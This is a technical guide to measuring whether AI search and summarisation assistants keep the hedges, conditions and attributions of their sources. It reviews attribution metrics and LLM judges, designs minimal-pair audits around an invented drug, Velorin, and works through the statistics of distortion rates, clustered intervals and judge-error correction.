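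The AIS instructions have no rule about hedges, and none of their worked examples tests one, though they are strict in other ways. In one example, an answer fails because it says the New York subway opened in "late 1904" when the document says only 1904. Answers also fail if they are misleadingly worded or lack important context, and annotators should consider whether the source's writer would agree with the answer. Someone who wrote "could" would presumably not agree with "cuts", so the unhedged Velorin answer ought to fail. But an annotator would have to notice the missing word without being told to look for it.

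The test can also miss a missing attribution, because it adds one to the claim it checks. Suppose a columnist writes that Velorin is the best drug of its kind. An assistant that repeats this opinion as fact would pass, because "according to the column, Velorin is the best drug of its kind" is accurate.

Rashkin and colleagues report the percentage of understandable answers that most annotators judged attributable. This percentage does not distinguish lost hedges from invented facts or wrong dates. They acknowledge that some uses may need a finer measure than a yes-or-no judgment.

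### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the second must be true if the first is. By this standard, "could cut" does not support "cuts", because the first can be true when the second is false. Tests are needed to show whether a trained model's estimates follow the standard this strictly.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used an entailment model called TRUE to score citations automatically. Their benchmark, ALCE, is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how such scoring works. Write φ(P, s) = 1 if the model decides that passage P entails statement s, and 0 otherwise. ALCE then calculates two scores:

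- **Citation recall** is 1 for a statement if φ = 1 for all its cited passages joined together, and 0 otherwise.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if the statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if it doesn't support the statement by itself and the other citations support it without that one.

Neither citation recall nor citation precision counts partial support. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the precision rule misses citations that support part of a statement. Recall judgments matched human labels 85.1% of the time and precision judgments 77.6%. They report no separate figure for hedges.

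The precision rule can penalise an answer for citing a cautious source. For example, an answer might state "Velorin cuts relapses by a third" and cite both the original page, which hedges the claim, and a news story that dropped the hedge. Together they appear to support the statement, so recall is 1. A strict entailment model would classify the news story as supporting the statement alone and the original page as not supporting it. The original page would then count as irrelevant, and the system could raise its precision by no longer citing it, even though it is the only page with the right level of certainty.

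*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) still uses an entailment model, and counts a claim as supported if the model gives entailment a probability of at least 0.5. When a second checker scored the same 9,226 claims, the overall support rates were 51.2% and 52.1%, but the two checkers disagreed on about a quarter of the individual claims. Similar overall rates are therefore weak evidence that two checkers accept the same claims, let alone that either handles words like "may" correctly.

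*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) notes that reported rates of unsupported citations depend on the checker as well as on the answers. It addresses this by using human labels to set the checker's threshold, so that the checker flags at least a chosen share of the unsupported citations. This is an improvement, but the guarantee covers only citations that the annotators labelled as unsupported, so the checker can still miss claims that have lost the source's hedges, conditions or hypothetical framing if the annotators accepted such claims.

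Few researchers have tested support checkers on modality directly. In the closest test described so far, by Anuyah and colleagues, language models often accepted a claim after its condition had been removed. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, built a checker with three verdicts: supported, refuted and insufficient. By their definitions, a page that says "could" is insufficient for an answer that says "does". But their test cases only remove evidence, replace it with irrelevant passages, or change names, numbers, dates and yes-or-no answers, so none changes the level of certainty. The "uncertainty" in the paper's full title refers to the checker's uncertainty about the evidence.

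Their results also show that a good score on one kind of error guarantees little about another. On their own test, the checker reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) of 0.91, against 0.73 for GPT-4o. On *HaluBench*, a separate collection of hallucinations, its F1 for spotting unsafe answers was 0.33, against 0.74 for GPT-4o. A checker that does well on swapped names and missing evidence may therefore still be poor at detecting a dropped hedge such as "could".

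Ignoring modality can help with other tasks, so some language tools may not respect it. *Blindness to Modality Helps Entailment Graph Mining* (2021) studied software that learns general rules from text, such as the rule that a company owns another after buying it. Including uncertain statements in the training data helped overall. A sentence like "The firm may buy its rival" is good evidence of how buying relates to owning, even though it isn't evidence that the firm bought anything.

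### Splitting an answer into claims

A long answer can be mostly right, so many checkers split it into short claims and verify each one. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) used four such methods (FaStFact, SAFE, FActScore and VeriScore) to compare summaries by people and by recent models. They checked the claims against outside knowledge, because checking only against the source penalises a writer who adds correct background. This is a sensible way to measure truth, but it can miss a lost hedge. An answer that states flatly that Velorin cuts relapses may pass because other websites say the same, even though the answer's own source was unsure.

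Splitting an answer into claims can also remove its hedges and conditions. Suppose the software reduces "Velorin could cut relapses by a third if an early signal holds" to "Velorin cuts relapses by a third". An answer that kept the hedge and condition would then produce the same claim as one that dropped them, and the checker would pass or fail both, depending on how strict it is. Developers should therefore read the extracted claims before trusting the scores.

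*WinSyn* (2026), a system for testing company question-answering tools, checks claims against the retrieved text and gives half credit for partial support:

score = (supported claims + 0.5 × partially supported claims) / all claims

Its judge should choose "partially supported" when the text has related evidence that does not fully confirm the claim, which fits the Velorin case. If an answer has five claims and only the one about relapses loses its hedge, the score is (4 + 0.5)/5 = 0.9. An answer with a small error in the drug's launch date could score the same. The average is therefore a poor measure of whether the most important claim kept its hedge, although the individual verdicts are also available.

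*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) uses a stricter formula, the plain share of claims that are supported, and warns that the formula specifies a target but does not validate the grader. In its example, an answer states that an account exceeded its limit, but a source can contain the same account and numbers and still show that the value was below the limit. Every name and number in the Velorin answer also matches its source.

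### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output according to written instructions. It can interpret "could", but whether the word affects its verdict depends on those instructions. FACTS Grounding, a benchmark from Google, has 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to about 32,000 tokens (word fragments). According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a response fails if even one claim is not grounded in the document. Under that rule, stating one hedged claim as certain should be enough to fail a long answer.

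The judges were much more lenient in practice. Jacovi and colleagues tried seven prompt templates for each of three judges on 402 human-labelled responses and chose the template with the best macro-F1. Even then, GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 45% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 56%. A template with a double-check lowered GPT-4o's figure to 18%, but GPT-4o then failed 39% of the good responses. These rates cover every kind of ungrounded claim, so the rate for lost hedges could be higher or lower.

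Jacovi and colleagues also asked the people writing the requests to avoid any that required analysing tone or the author's intent. Models can still lose hedges when they summarise the medical and legal documents in the collection, but the benchmark was not designed to measure this. The current version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses the same requests with newer judges. These judges may well make fewer mistakes, but the overall score still doesn't distinguish a lost hedge from an invented fact.

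Whether a judge penalizes a lost hedge can depend on a few words in its prompt. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) tells its judge to choose "fully supported" if most of the information in a statement comes from the documents. If an answer drops "could" and says "Velorin cuts relapses by a third", the drug, the outcome and the number still come from the documents, so a judge could follow the prompt exactly and give full marks. *Averaging Bias* (2026) is stricter, requiring direct support for every factual claim and telling the judge to fail a sentence when in doubt. But its prompt also says that paraphrasing is acceptable and "only factual content matters", so the verdict depends on whether the judge treats "could" as factual content or as style.

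Some definitions of faithfulness do mention certainty. The grading rubric in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* requires a summary to keep a claim's strength and has a separate label for claims that become weaker. The documents contain false or controversial claims by design, so the rubric is mainly meant to catch models that soften them, which is the opposite of the Velorin fault.

*NLPCC 2026 Task 10* (2026) describes an entry in a competition with a label for the Velorin fault. The label, "Overstate", applies to a claim that "extends or strengthens what the paper establishes". Of the 2,162 labelled development examples, 375 (17%) have this label. The competition scores checkers by macro-F1, which weights all labels equally, so "Overstate" counts for a quarter of the score despite being less common than "Supported".

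Even so, a checker could miss every overstatement without getting a very low score. Suppose it labels all 375 overstatements as "Supported" and gets everything else right. Its accuracy would be 83% and its macro-F1 would be 0.71, with an F1 of 0 for "Overstate", 0.85 for "Supported" and 1 for each of the other two labels. A separate F1 for "Overstate" would reveal the problem, but that label covers both lost hedges and claims that became broader, so the score wouldn't measure changes in certainty alone.

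The table gives the most likely verdict on the flat Velorin answer under each written definition.

| Check | Credit for partial support | Verdict on the flat answer |
|---|---|---|
| AIS | None | Fail |
| ALCE | None | Fail, if the entailment model is strict |
| FACTS Grounding | None | Fail, if the judge notices |
| *WinSyn* | Half | Half credit |
| *Who is the Agent to Blame?* | Separate label | Probably full support |
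| *Averaging Bias* | None | Depends on whether "could" counts as factual |
| *NLPCC 2026 Task 10* | Separate labels | Overstated |

*AttributionBench* (2024) tested the checkers instead of the answers, and found that GPT-4 and a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 still had great difficulty judging attribution. Those models are now obsolete, but testing the checkers is still the right method, because a checker can miss an error that its definition of attribution should catch.

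### A rubric with six questions on certainty

Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, took a different approach. They had a language model write 30 questions for judging whether a summary is faithful, in five groups of six. One group, "Certainty Calibration", asks the following, in shortened form:

1. Does the summary present a tentative or conditional claim as certain?
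2. Does it add confidence with words like "proves" or "exactly"?
3. Does it report probabilities and likelihoods accurately?
4. Does it omit hedges such as "may" or "suggests"?
5. Does it credit claims to the same people and studies as the source?
6. Does it turn a hypothesis or preliminary finding into an established fact?

These questions cover the loss of hedges such as "could", the loss of conditions such as "if", and the failure to say who made a claim. At least six questions in the other groups also concern certainty or conditions, including one about describing a planned event as though it had happened.

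The judge scores each question from 1 to 10, and the software averages the scores within each of five groups. A small neural network, trained on human labels for English texts, turns the averages into a verdict. Sheth and colleagues wanted a judge that would work in languages without human labels, so they tested it mostly on languages other than English. They reported balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on faithful texts and its accuracy on unfaithful ones.

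| Judge and task | Plain prompt | Best competing method | 30-question rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (235B), summaries | 70.1 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3 (235B), RAG answers | 76.7 | 78.1 | 81.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, summaries | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b, RAG answers | 80.9 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

The rubric raised Qwen3's score by about three points over the best alternative, but made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b's. Part of the gain came from training a network to combine the rubric answers into a verdict. When Qwen3 combined them itself, it scored 74.3 on summaries and only 77.2 on RAG answers, barely better than with a plain prompt.

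Sheth and colleagues don't report accuracy for lost hedges separately, so their results don't show whether the six questions detect them. The human labels only record whether a text was faithful. The network could have learned to rely mainly on the groups of questions about contradictions and invented facts, and the overall accuracy would look the same.

The RAG results are even less informative about certainty, because that task used a different set of 30 questions, only one of which directly asks whether the answer reflects the evidence's level of certainty. If that question's score fell from 10 to 1 and nothing else changed, its group's average would fall by just 1.5 points. A developer checking a search assistant would do better to use the six questions from the summary set and record their scores separately.

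The six questions need rewording first, because a high score seems bad on four of them ("Does it omit hedges?") and good on the other two ("Does it report probabilities accurately?"). If they were all worded in the same direction, a bad score on one wouldn't cancel a bad score on another. Asking about each group separately is also worthwhile if the extra requests are acceptable. In Sheth and colleagues' tests, writing and scoring the questions group by group was 1.5 to 2.4 points more accurate than writing them all in one request and scoring them all in another.

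### Testing a metric by removing hedges

A developer doesn't need to know how a metric works to find out whether it notices lost hedges. The test is to give it an accurate answer and a copy without the hedge, and see whether the score falls:

1. Choose a hedged source passage and write an answer that keeps its certainty and conditions.
2. Write copies that remove only the hedge, only the condition, or both. Correct the grammar but change nothing else.
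3. Add a reworded answer with the same certainty, and one with a wrong number.
4. Run every version through the complete checker with the same source, including any step that splits answers into claims.
5. Compare the scores. The copies without their hedges or conditions should score clearly lower than both the original and the reworded answer.

The reworded answer shows how much the score falls when only the phrasing changes, and the answer with the wrong number shows whether the metric detects errors at all. The next table applies the test to the simplest metric, the share of an answer's words that appear in the source. The source is "If the early signal holds, Velorin could cut relapses by a third", and "cut" and "cuts" again count as the same word.

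| Answer | Words found in the source | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Velorin could cut relapses by a third if the early signal holds. | 12 of 12 (100%) | Stay high |
| Velorin could cut relapses by a third. | 7 of 7 (100%) | Fall |
| Velorin cuts relapses by a third if the early signal holds. | 11 of 11 (100%) | Fall |
| Velorin cuts relapses by a third. | 6 of 6 (100%) | Fall |
| Relapses might fall by a third with Velorin, provided the early signal is confirmed. | 8 of 14 (57%) | Stay high |
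| Velorin could cut relapses by a half if the early signal holds. | 11 of 12 (92%) | Fall |

Removing the hedge, the condition or both does not lower the metric's score, but an accurate rewording lowers it by 43 points. A developer who used this score to choose between two systems would prefer one that states possibilities as facts over one that paraphrases them accurately.

When a metric uses a threshold to decide whether an answer is supported, the result can hide a difference in scores. Suppose an entailment model gives the accurate answer a probability of 0.97 and the flat one 0.62. With a threshold of 0.5, the metric would report both as supported. Raising the threshold might solve the problem, provided that the reworded answer still passes.

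One sentence is too few to judge a metric, so the test needs many passages on different subjects. The developer should report the share of flattened answers that the metric detects, with separate figures for missing hedges, conditions and speakers. A single average could hide the fact that a metric detects a missing "may" but not a missing "if".

The developer should also test answers that add a hedge the source lacks, because a metric that rewards cautious words would do well on hedged sources. If the source reads "In a completed trial, Velorin cut relapses by a third", then "Velorin may have cut relapses by a third in a completed trial" should score lower than the same sentence without "may have".

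## Building and scoring a test of certainty preservation

To audit a search assistant, a developer needs a metric that detects missing hedges, a set of pages and questions, a list of what each answer should contain, and enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. A good audit uses real pages to measure how often hedges are lost in ordinary use and invented pages to find out what causes the loss.

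### Collecting real pages

The real pages should be a random sample of those the system retrieved for users' questions. A hand-picked sample will mostly contain hedges that are easy to spot. The developer should save each full page as well as the text the model received, because a caveat can be on the page but missing from that text.

Two people then list the claims that a good answer to each question would need, along with each claim's level of certainty, condition and speaker. They finish the list and settle their disagreements before they see any answers, because a labeller who has already read "Velorin cuts relapses by a third" may treat the page's "could" as a formality. The list should include only what the question calls for. A user who asks how much Velorin cuts relapses doesn't need to know its price, and counting the price as an omission would penalise a short answer.

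### Writing minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two test inputs that differ only in the feature being tested, here the certainty marker. An example is "Velorin cuts relapses by a third" and "Velorin may cut relapses by a third". If a system consistently gives the same unhedged answer to both, its answers don't reflect the "may".

Basmov and colleagues, who wrote the sentences about the Zogloxians, had ChatGPT draft the altered versions, then reviewed and edited each one by hand. They kept the passages very short so that they could trace a wrong answer to the altered words. They also left worked examples out of the prompt, because a model could copy their regular pattern without understanding it. A developer who follows this method should search for each invented name before using it, since a plausible drug name may already be in use. The developer should also use new names in each round, because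 models may have trained on the old ones.

Three things should vary:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Marker | None; "probably"; "may"; "it is unclear whether"; "if the early signal holds"; "would have, had patients kept taking it"; "the manufacturer says"; "reportedly" |
| Distance from the claim | Same sentence; previous sentence; section heading; note at the top of the page |
| Question | "How much does Velorin cut relapses?"; "Does Velorin cut relapses?"; "What is known about Velorin?" |

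Seven markers at four distances, plus the unmarked version, make 29 pages per claim. Asking three questions about each page gives 87 tests per claim. With a budget of 1,740 tests, a developer could run all 87 tests on 20 claims or about 17 tests on each of 100 claims. The second plan is better because tests of the same claim tend to succeed or fail together. Each claim's 17 tests should include its unmarked version.

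Kwon found that "probably" affects models more than "reportedly" does, and that an explicit note that a claim was unverified falls between the two. A test that used only "may" would miss these differences between markers. For finer steps between "probably" and "possibly", *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) provides a lexicon of hedging expressions, each with the range of confidence that a group of language models assigned to it.

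The gap between the scores for the "How much" and "Does" questions measures how far a presupposition leads the system astray.

A company can add the invented pages to a test copy of its document index, and the developer of a web assistant can substitute them for the search results. An outsider testing a public assistant can't do either, and publishing fake drug pages for it to find could mislead patients. A warning on those pages would protect patients but would itself be a certainty marker. Outside testers are therefore mostly limited to real pages.

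### Firm sources and stress cases

About half the invented pages should make firm claims, because otherwise a system could score well by adding "may" to every claim. If 80 of 100 test pages use "may" and 20 report a completed trial, this system would get 80% of the claims right. An even split would lower its score to 50%. Scoring the two groups separately would also expose the problem, since the system would get 100% on hedged pages and 0% on firm ones.

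Stress cases cover situations where the right wording depends on more than one sentence:

| Case | What the system receives | What a correct answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | One speculation on one, three or ten pages, either word for word or reworded | Keeps the same level however many copies there are |
| Confirmation | The old projection and a report of a completed trial | Drops the hedge and cites the trial |
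| Leading question | "Why is Velorin so good at preventing relapses?", with only the early projection | Says that the benefit is unproven |
| Demand for brevity | "In three words, how much does Velorin cut relapses?" | Says "not yet known" or similar |
| Old forecast | A January prediction of approval by March, in answer to a question asked in June | Dates the forecast and looks for the outcome |

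Without the confirmation case, a system that always copied its most cautious source would score well on the audit. The audit includes reworded copies because a system tested only on identical reprints could look safer than it is.

The audit should use the same prompt, search tool and settings as the live product. Turning off the randomness in a model's word choice would make scores steadier, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. When Belem and colleagues turned it off, distortion rose by 9–20%. A better way to reduce noise is to ask each question several times and average the scores. In Miller's worked example, two answers per question cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and four cut it by half. More repeats could cut it by two-thirds at most, because the choice of questions also adds variance.

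### The scores

Du and colleagues defined five scores that can be used with any set of labelled claims. N is the number of cue–target pairs that the answers should contain, and R is the number of those pairs whose target appears in the answers at any level of certainty.

| Score | Formula | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Retained | R / N | The claim appears at all |
| Same level | K / R | K claims keep the source's level |
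| Made flat | F / R | F hedged claims become flat assertions |
| Partly inflated | P / R | P claims move towards certainty but keep some hedge |
| Deflated | D / R | D claims become less certain |

Hedged and firm sources need separate tables, since a firm claim has no hedge to lose. Claims whose meaning the answer reverses ("Velorin does not cut relapses") need their own row so that the rows add up to R. Lost conditions and lost speakers also need separate rates. The first is the share of retained claims with a condition in the source that lost it, and the second is the same share for claims with a speaker.

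Belem and colleagues' measure compares the wording directly instead of sorting it into levels. It uses the difference δ defined earlier, which is positive when the answer is more certain than its source. For n pairs of texts:

- CD = (number of pairs with δ ≠ 0) / n
- CD↑ = (number with δ > 0) / n
- CD↓ = (number with δ < 0) / n

Certainty distortion (CD) is the sum of CD↑ and CD↓, and CD↑ divided by CD↓ shows whether a system tends to raise or lower certainty. A change from "may" to "may well" counts as a distortion if the judge notices it, even when both phrases belong to the same level. CD can therefore be higher than the level-based scores suggest, and a report should include both measures.

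A language model can assign the certainty levels, though not perfectly. Du and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash their definitions and one short clinical snippet at a time, and it chose the right level 78.4% of the time. Its F1 score was 94.6 out of 100 for "certain absent" but only 67.0 for "possible", which is easy to confuse with the levels next to it. Their prompt also required the model to copy out the shortest phrase that determined the level. This requirement is worth adopting because it lets a person check a label in seconds.

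### Omitted claims

Four of the five level-based scores ignore omitted claims, so a system can improve them by omitting more claims. Suppose a system should report 400 claims and retains 300, of which 165 keep their level and 105 become flat. Its same-level score is 165/300, or 55%. If it dropped the 105 flat claims, the score would rise to 165/195, or 85%, although users would get no more claims at the right level. The share retained would fall from 75% to 49%, so the two numbers should always appear together.

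Omissions shouldn't count as distortions either, since an answer of "not yet known" misleads nobody. Retention is most informative when the developer reports it for each level of certainty. A system that keeps 90% of firm claims but only 40% of hedged ones will make the subject seem more settled than it is, even if every sentence is accurate.

### Judging a pair of texts

A developer can adapt Belem and colleagues' pairwise comparison to an assistant's answers, with any capable model as the judge:

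1. Take the sentence in the answer that states the claim, and the source passage it came from, including any heading or note that qualifies it.
2. Call them Text A and Text B. Labels such as "original" and "modified" could bias the judge.
3. Ask which text presents its main finding more confidently, on the same five-point scale. The judge must write out its reasoning before it chooses.
4. Swap the texts and ask again in a fresh request.
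5. Convert each verdict to a number from −2 (the source is clearly more certain) to +2 (the answer is clearly more certain), and combine the two.

| Verdict with the source first | Verdict with the answer first | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer clearly more certain | Answer clearly more certain | +2 |
| Answer clearly more certain | Answer slightly more certain | +1 |
| Answer slightly more certain | Source slightly more certain | 0, flagged as inconsistent |

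When the verdicts agree on direction but not on strength, the weaker one counts. In the scientific tasks, 7–18% of pairs were inconsistent, depending on the model and task. Belem and colleagues passed these pairs to a stronger model, GPT-5.1, which called half of them ties and couldn't settle another third. It found a decrease in certainty in 11.3% and an increase in 4.2%. Counting all the inconsistent pairs as ties is therefore reasonable, though it probably misses a few more decreases than increases.

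Belem and colleagues tested the judge by having other models edit scientific findings to make them more certain, less certain or equally certain. The edits were typically two to four words long. Each row shows how many of 100 pairs the judge got right.

| Judge | Less certain | More certain | Same |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 52 | 69 | 76 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 88 | 80 | 73 |
| gpt-5.4-mini with written reasoning | 99 | 91 | 62 |

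The smallest model missed almost half of the decreases in certainty, so saving money on the judge can make the scores unreliable. Having the judge write out its reasoning made it better at finding real changes but worse at identifying cases where nothing had changed. Belem and colleagues read more than 60 of the inconsistent cases and found that the judge's reasoning often described a difference as minimal, but the judge still labelled it a change.

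This method was validated only for pairs of texts that make the same claim. An assistant's answer may merge claims from several pages, so the verdict is meaningful only if the matching in step 1 is correct. A person should check a sample of the matches.

### What the validation supports

Each of the 129 online workers judged 20 of 240 pairs, so about 11 people saw each pair. Their agreement was only about 0.25. Belem and colleagues then used Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well each person's verdicts matched the average verdict of everyone else. The average person scored 0.34 and the judge scored 0.47.

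The judge therefore predicts the group's opinion better than a typical member does, but this is a modest standard because the members agree so little. The group also consisted of American adults with university degrees who were judging scientific findings, so a developer of a clinical tool can't assume that doctors reading X-ray reports would give the same verdicts.

Low agreement between individuals doesn't make their average useless. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool in psychological testing, estimates the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability r of one:

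reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.25 and k = 11, the result is about 0.79. This treats the agreement figure as the reliability of a single rater, which is only roughly right. Individual verdicts are noisy, but combining enough of them reveals a shared signal.

Agreement between labellers also depends on the size of the change. When three of the researchers labelled 150 of the edited pairs, their agreement was about 0.74 on pairs with a deliberate change and 0.22 on pairs meant to match. People can tell "could cut" from "cuts", but they disagree about whether "we show" is weaker than "our findings demonstrate".

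A developer can therefore use the judge to estimate, over hundreds of pairs, how often a system changes the certainty of its sources, to see whether it tends to overstate or understate that certainty, and to compare two systems that differ by a wide margin. The validation doesn't justify using the judge to block a single answer that it rated "slightly" more certain than its source, or to choose between two systems that differ by only two points.

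### A worked audit

Suppose an audit of real pages has 400 hedged claims, and the system retains 300 of them. Of those 300, 165 keep their original level of certainty, 105 lose their hedges entirely, 20 become more certain but are still hedged, and 10 become less certain.

| Score | Count | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained | 300 of 400 | 75.0% | 70.5–79.0% |
| Same level | 165 of 300 | 55.0% | 49.3–60.5% |
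| Made flat | 105 of 300 | 35.0% | 29.8–40.6% |
| Partly inflated | 20 of 300 | 6.7% | 4.4–10.1% |
| Deflated | 10 of 300 | 3.3% | 1.8–6.0% |

If the pairwise judge found the same changes, CD would be 135/300, or 45%. CD↑ would be 41.7% and CD↓ 3.3%, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. Of the 400 claims that users should have seen, 41% appeared in the answers at the right level of certainty, 26% appeared as flat assertions and 25% were missing.

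The familiar formula for a 95% interval around a rate p is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the flat claims, this gives 35% ± 5.4 points, or 29.6–40.4%. The table uses the Wilson interval, which behaves better when an outcome is rare:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The two methods give nearly the same interval at 35%, but they differ near 0% and 100%. If a system flattened none of 30 claims, the familiar formula would give an interval of zero width, which implies certainty that the system never flattens a claim. The Wilson interval would run from 0 to 11%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, the familiar 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

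Both formulas assume that the 300 claims are independent, and claims from the same page are not. If the system never received the note at the top of a page saying that its figures are projections, it will probably flatten every figure on it. Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, estimates how much this matters:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here m is the average number of claims per page, and ρ measures how alike the outcomes are for claims from the same page, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The interval widens by a factor of the square root of the design effect. If the 300 retained claims come from 50 pages, m is 6, and the interval for the share made flat changes with ρ as follows.

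| ρ | Design effect | Margin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | ± 5.4 points | 29.6–40.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | ± 6.6 points | 28.4–41.6% |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | ± 7.6 points | 27.4–42.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | ± 10.1 points | 24.9–45.1% |

At ρ = 0.2, the 300 claims give only as much information as 150 independent ones. These values of ρ are realistic. In three real tests with related questions, Miller found that allowing for the grouping made the standard errors 1.1, 1.9 and 3.1 times as large. Given the group sizes, these increases imply values of ρ from about 0.1 to 0.5.

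A developer with the full results doesn't need to guess ρ. Miller's formula calculates the error directly from the scores, where s is 1 for a flattened claim and 0 for any other, and s̄ is the average:

SE² (clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × the sum of (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄) over every ordered pair of different claims from the same page

Another method is to draw 50 pages at random from the original 50, allowing repeats, and recalculate the rate. After thousands of rounds, the middle 95% of the rates is the interval. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, does this by resampling whole groups. All these methods need enough pages. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum, and Bowyer and colleagues found that grouped intervals based on the familiar formula were also too narrow with little data. An audit of 300 claims would reveal little if they came from only ten long pages.

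**Comparing two systems.** If both systems answer the same questions, the developer should compare them claim by claim. When each system's rate has a standard error of 3.9 points, treating the results as unrelated gives a margin of ± 10.8 points on the difference. Comparing claim by claim narrows it to ± 7.6 points if the systems tend to fail on the same claims, with a correlation of 0.5. Both scores should cover all 400 claims, not just the retained ones, because the systems will have retained different claims. Comparing eight markers and four distances as well will produce some "significant" differences by chance, so *evalci* adjusts its significance tests for the number of comparisons.

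### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The intervals so far assume that every label is right. If a language model assigned the labels, its errors can shift the rate itself, and a larger sample won't help. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction from 1978 that statisticians developed for imperfect tests. People label a sample of the answers, and the developer compares their labels with the judge's to find two numbers:

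- q₁, the share of truly flattened claims that the judge flags
- q₀, the share of other claims that the judge correctly leaves alone

If the judge flags a share p of all claims, the corrected rate is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

If the judge in the worked audit has q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.85, the corrected rate is (0.35 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.20/0.75, or 27%. The raw rate of 35% is eight points too high because most claims are fine and the judge wrongly flags 15% of them.

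The human sample is limited too, which adds uncertainty. With m₁ flattened and m₀ other claims in it, the variance of the corrected rate is about

(Var(p) + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

With 100 human labels of each kind and a design effect of 2, the interval runs from 14% to 39%. The m₀ term is about ten times the m₁ term, so most further labels should go to claims that were not flattened. Lee and colleagues automate this choice by starting with about ten labels of each kind and then working out where more would help most.

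Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows when the correction fails. The correction divides by Youden's J, which equals q₀ + q₁ − 1 and is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. A small J therefore magnifies every error. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, a judge had a J of 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's.

That difference can mislead a developer who reuses one human-labeled sample for two systems. Suppose a second system also flattens 27% of claims but paraphrases more freely, and the judge's q₀ on its answers is 0.75 instead of 0.85. The judge would flag 42% of its claims. Correcting with the first system's numbers gives 36%, so the second system would seem almost ten points worse even though the two are equal. Fiedler found a real case where using a shared correction led to a confident but wrong conclusion about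 which model was better. Developers can guard against this by having people label some answers from every system, and by distrusting a comparison if J is low or clearly differs between systems.

### Setting a release threshold

Belem and colleagues say that the acceptable amount of change depends on the application, and no general figure could suit both a film guide and a drug guide. A developer can still derive a threshold from what each error would cost a user. For a drug guide, the costs might be 10 for a flattened claim, 3 for a partly inflated one, 2 for a deflated one and 1 for an omission. The worked audit then has a total cost of

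105 × 10 + 20 × 3 + 10 × 2 + 100 × 1 = 1,230, or 3.1 per claim

Suppose a system that omits more claims leaves out 200 of the 400, flattens 50, partly inflates 10 and deflates 10. Its total penalty is 750, or 1.9 per claim, so it is the better choice for this guide even though it conveys fewer claims at the right level (130 against 165). The ranking would reverse only if the penalty for an omission were above 5.8. The penalties are judgments, but writing them down lets other people challenge them, and the break-even point shows whether a disagreement would change the ranking.

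The penalties also depend on the claim. If a page states firmly that people with kidney disease must not take Velorin, an answer that they "may wish to avoid it" is a deflation that could injure someone. Warnings need a separate table with high penalties for deflation and omission.

An average can hide a few serious errors, so the share of hedged claims that get flattened also needs an upper limit. Traffic figures help to set that limit. If a drug guide answers 10,000 questions a day and a quarter of the answers convey a hedged claim, flattening 2% of those claims would mislead up to 50 people a day. A developer who finds that number unacceptable needs a lower limit.

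The system should pass only if the top of the interval, not just the measured rate, is below the limit. To show that the rate is under 2%, a developer would need about 190 independent claims if none were flattened, or about 750 if 1% were. A design effect of 2 doubles both numbers. A judge with q₀ = 0.85 would flag about 15% of the claims from a flawless system, so people have to check every flagged claim and a sample of the rest.

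The developer should set the limit and define an error before running the audit. Counting only clear differences gives much lower error rates than counting every difference, and a team under pressure to release could easily justify the more lenient definition after seeing the results.

### Sampling live answers

Users' questions change, websites change and suppliers update their models, so a pass applies only to the system as it was when tested. After release, the developer should keep the question, the retrieved text and the answer for a random sample of requests, with personal details removed. It should save the text when the system retrieves it, because a page that used "could" in March may describe a completed trial by June.

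Most live answers may contain no hedged claims, so sampling them all at the same rate would waste effort. Software can sort the answers by whether their sources contain hedge words, and reviewers can then check a larger share of the hedged group. The overall error rate must then weight each group by its share of all answers. Suppose 20% of answers have hedged sources. Reviewers check 300 of these and find an error in 18 (6%), then check 100 of the others and find an error in one (1%), perhaps because the software missed a hedge in a heading. The overall rate is 0.2 × 6% + 0.8 × 1% = 2%. Dividing the 19 errors by the 400 answers checked would overstate it at 4.8%.

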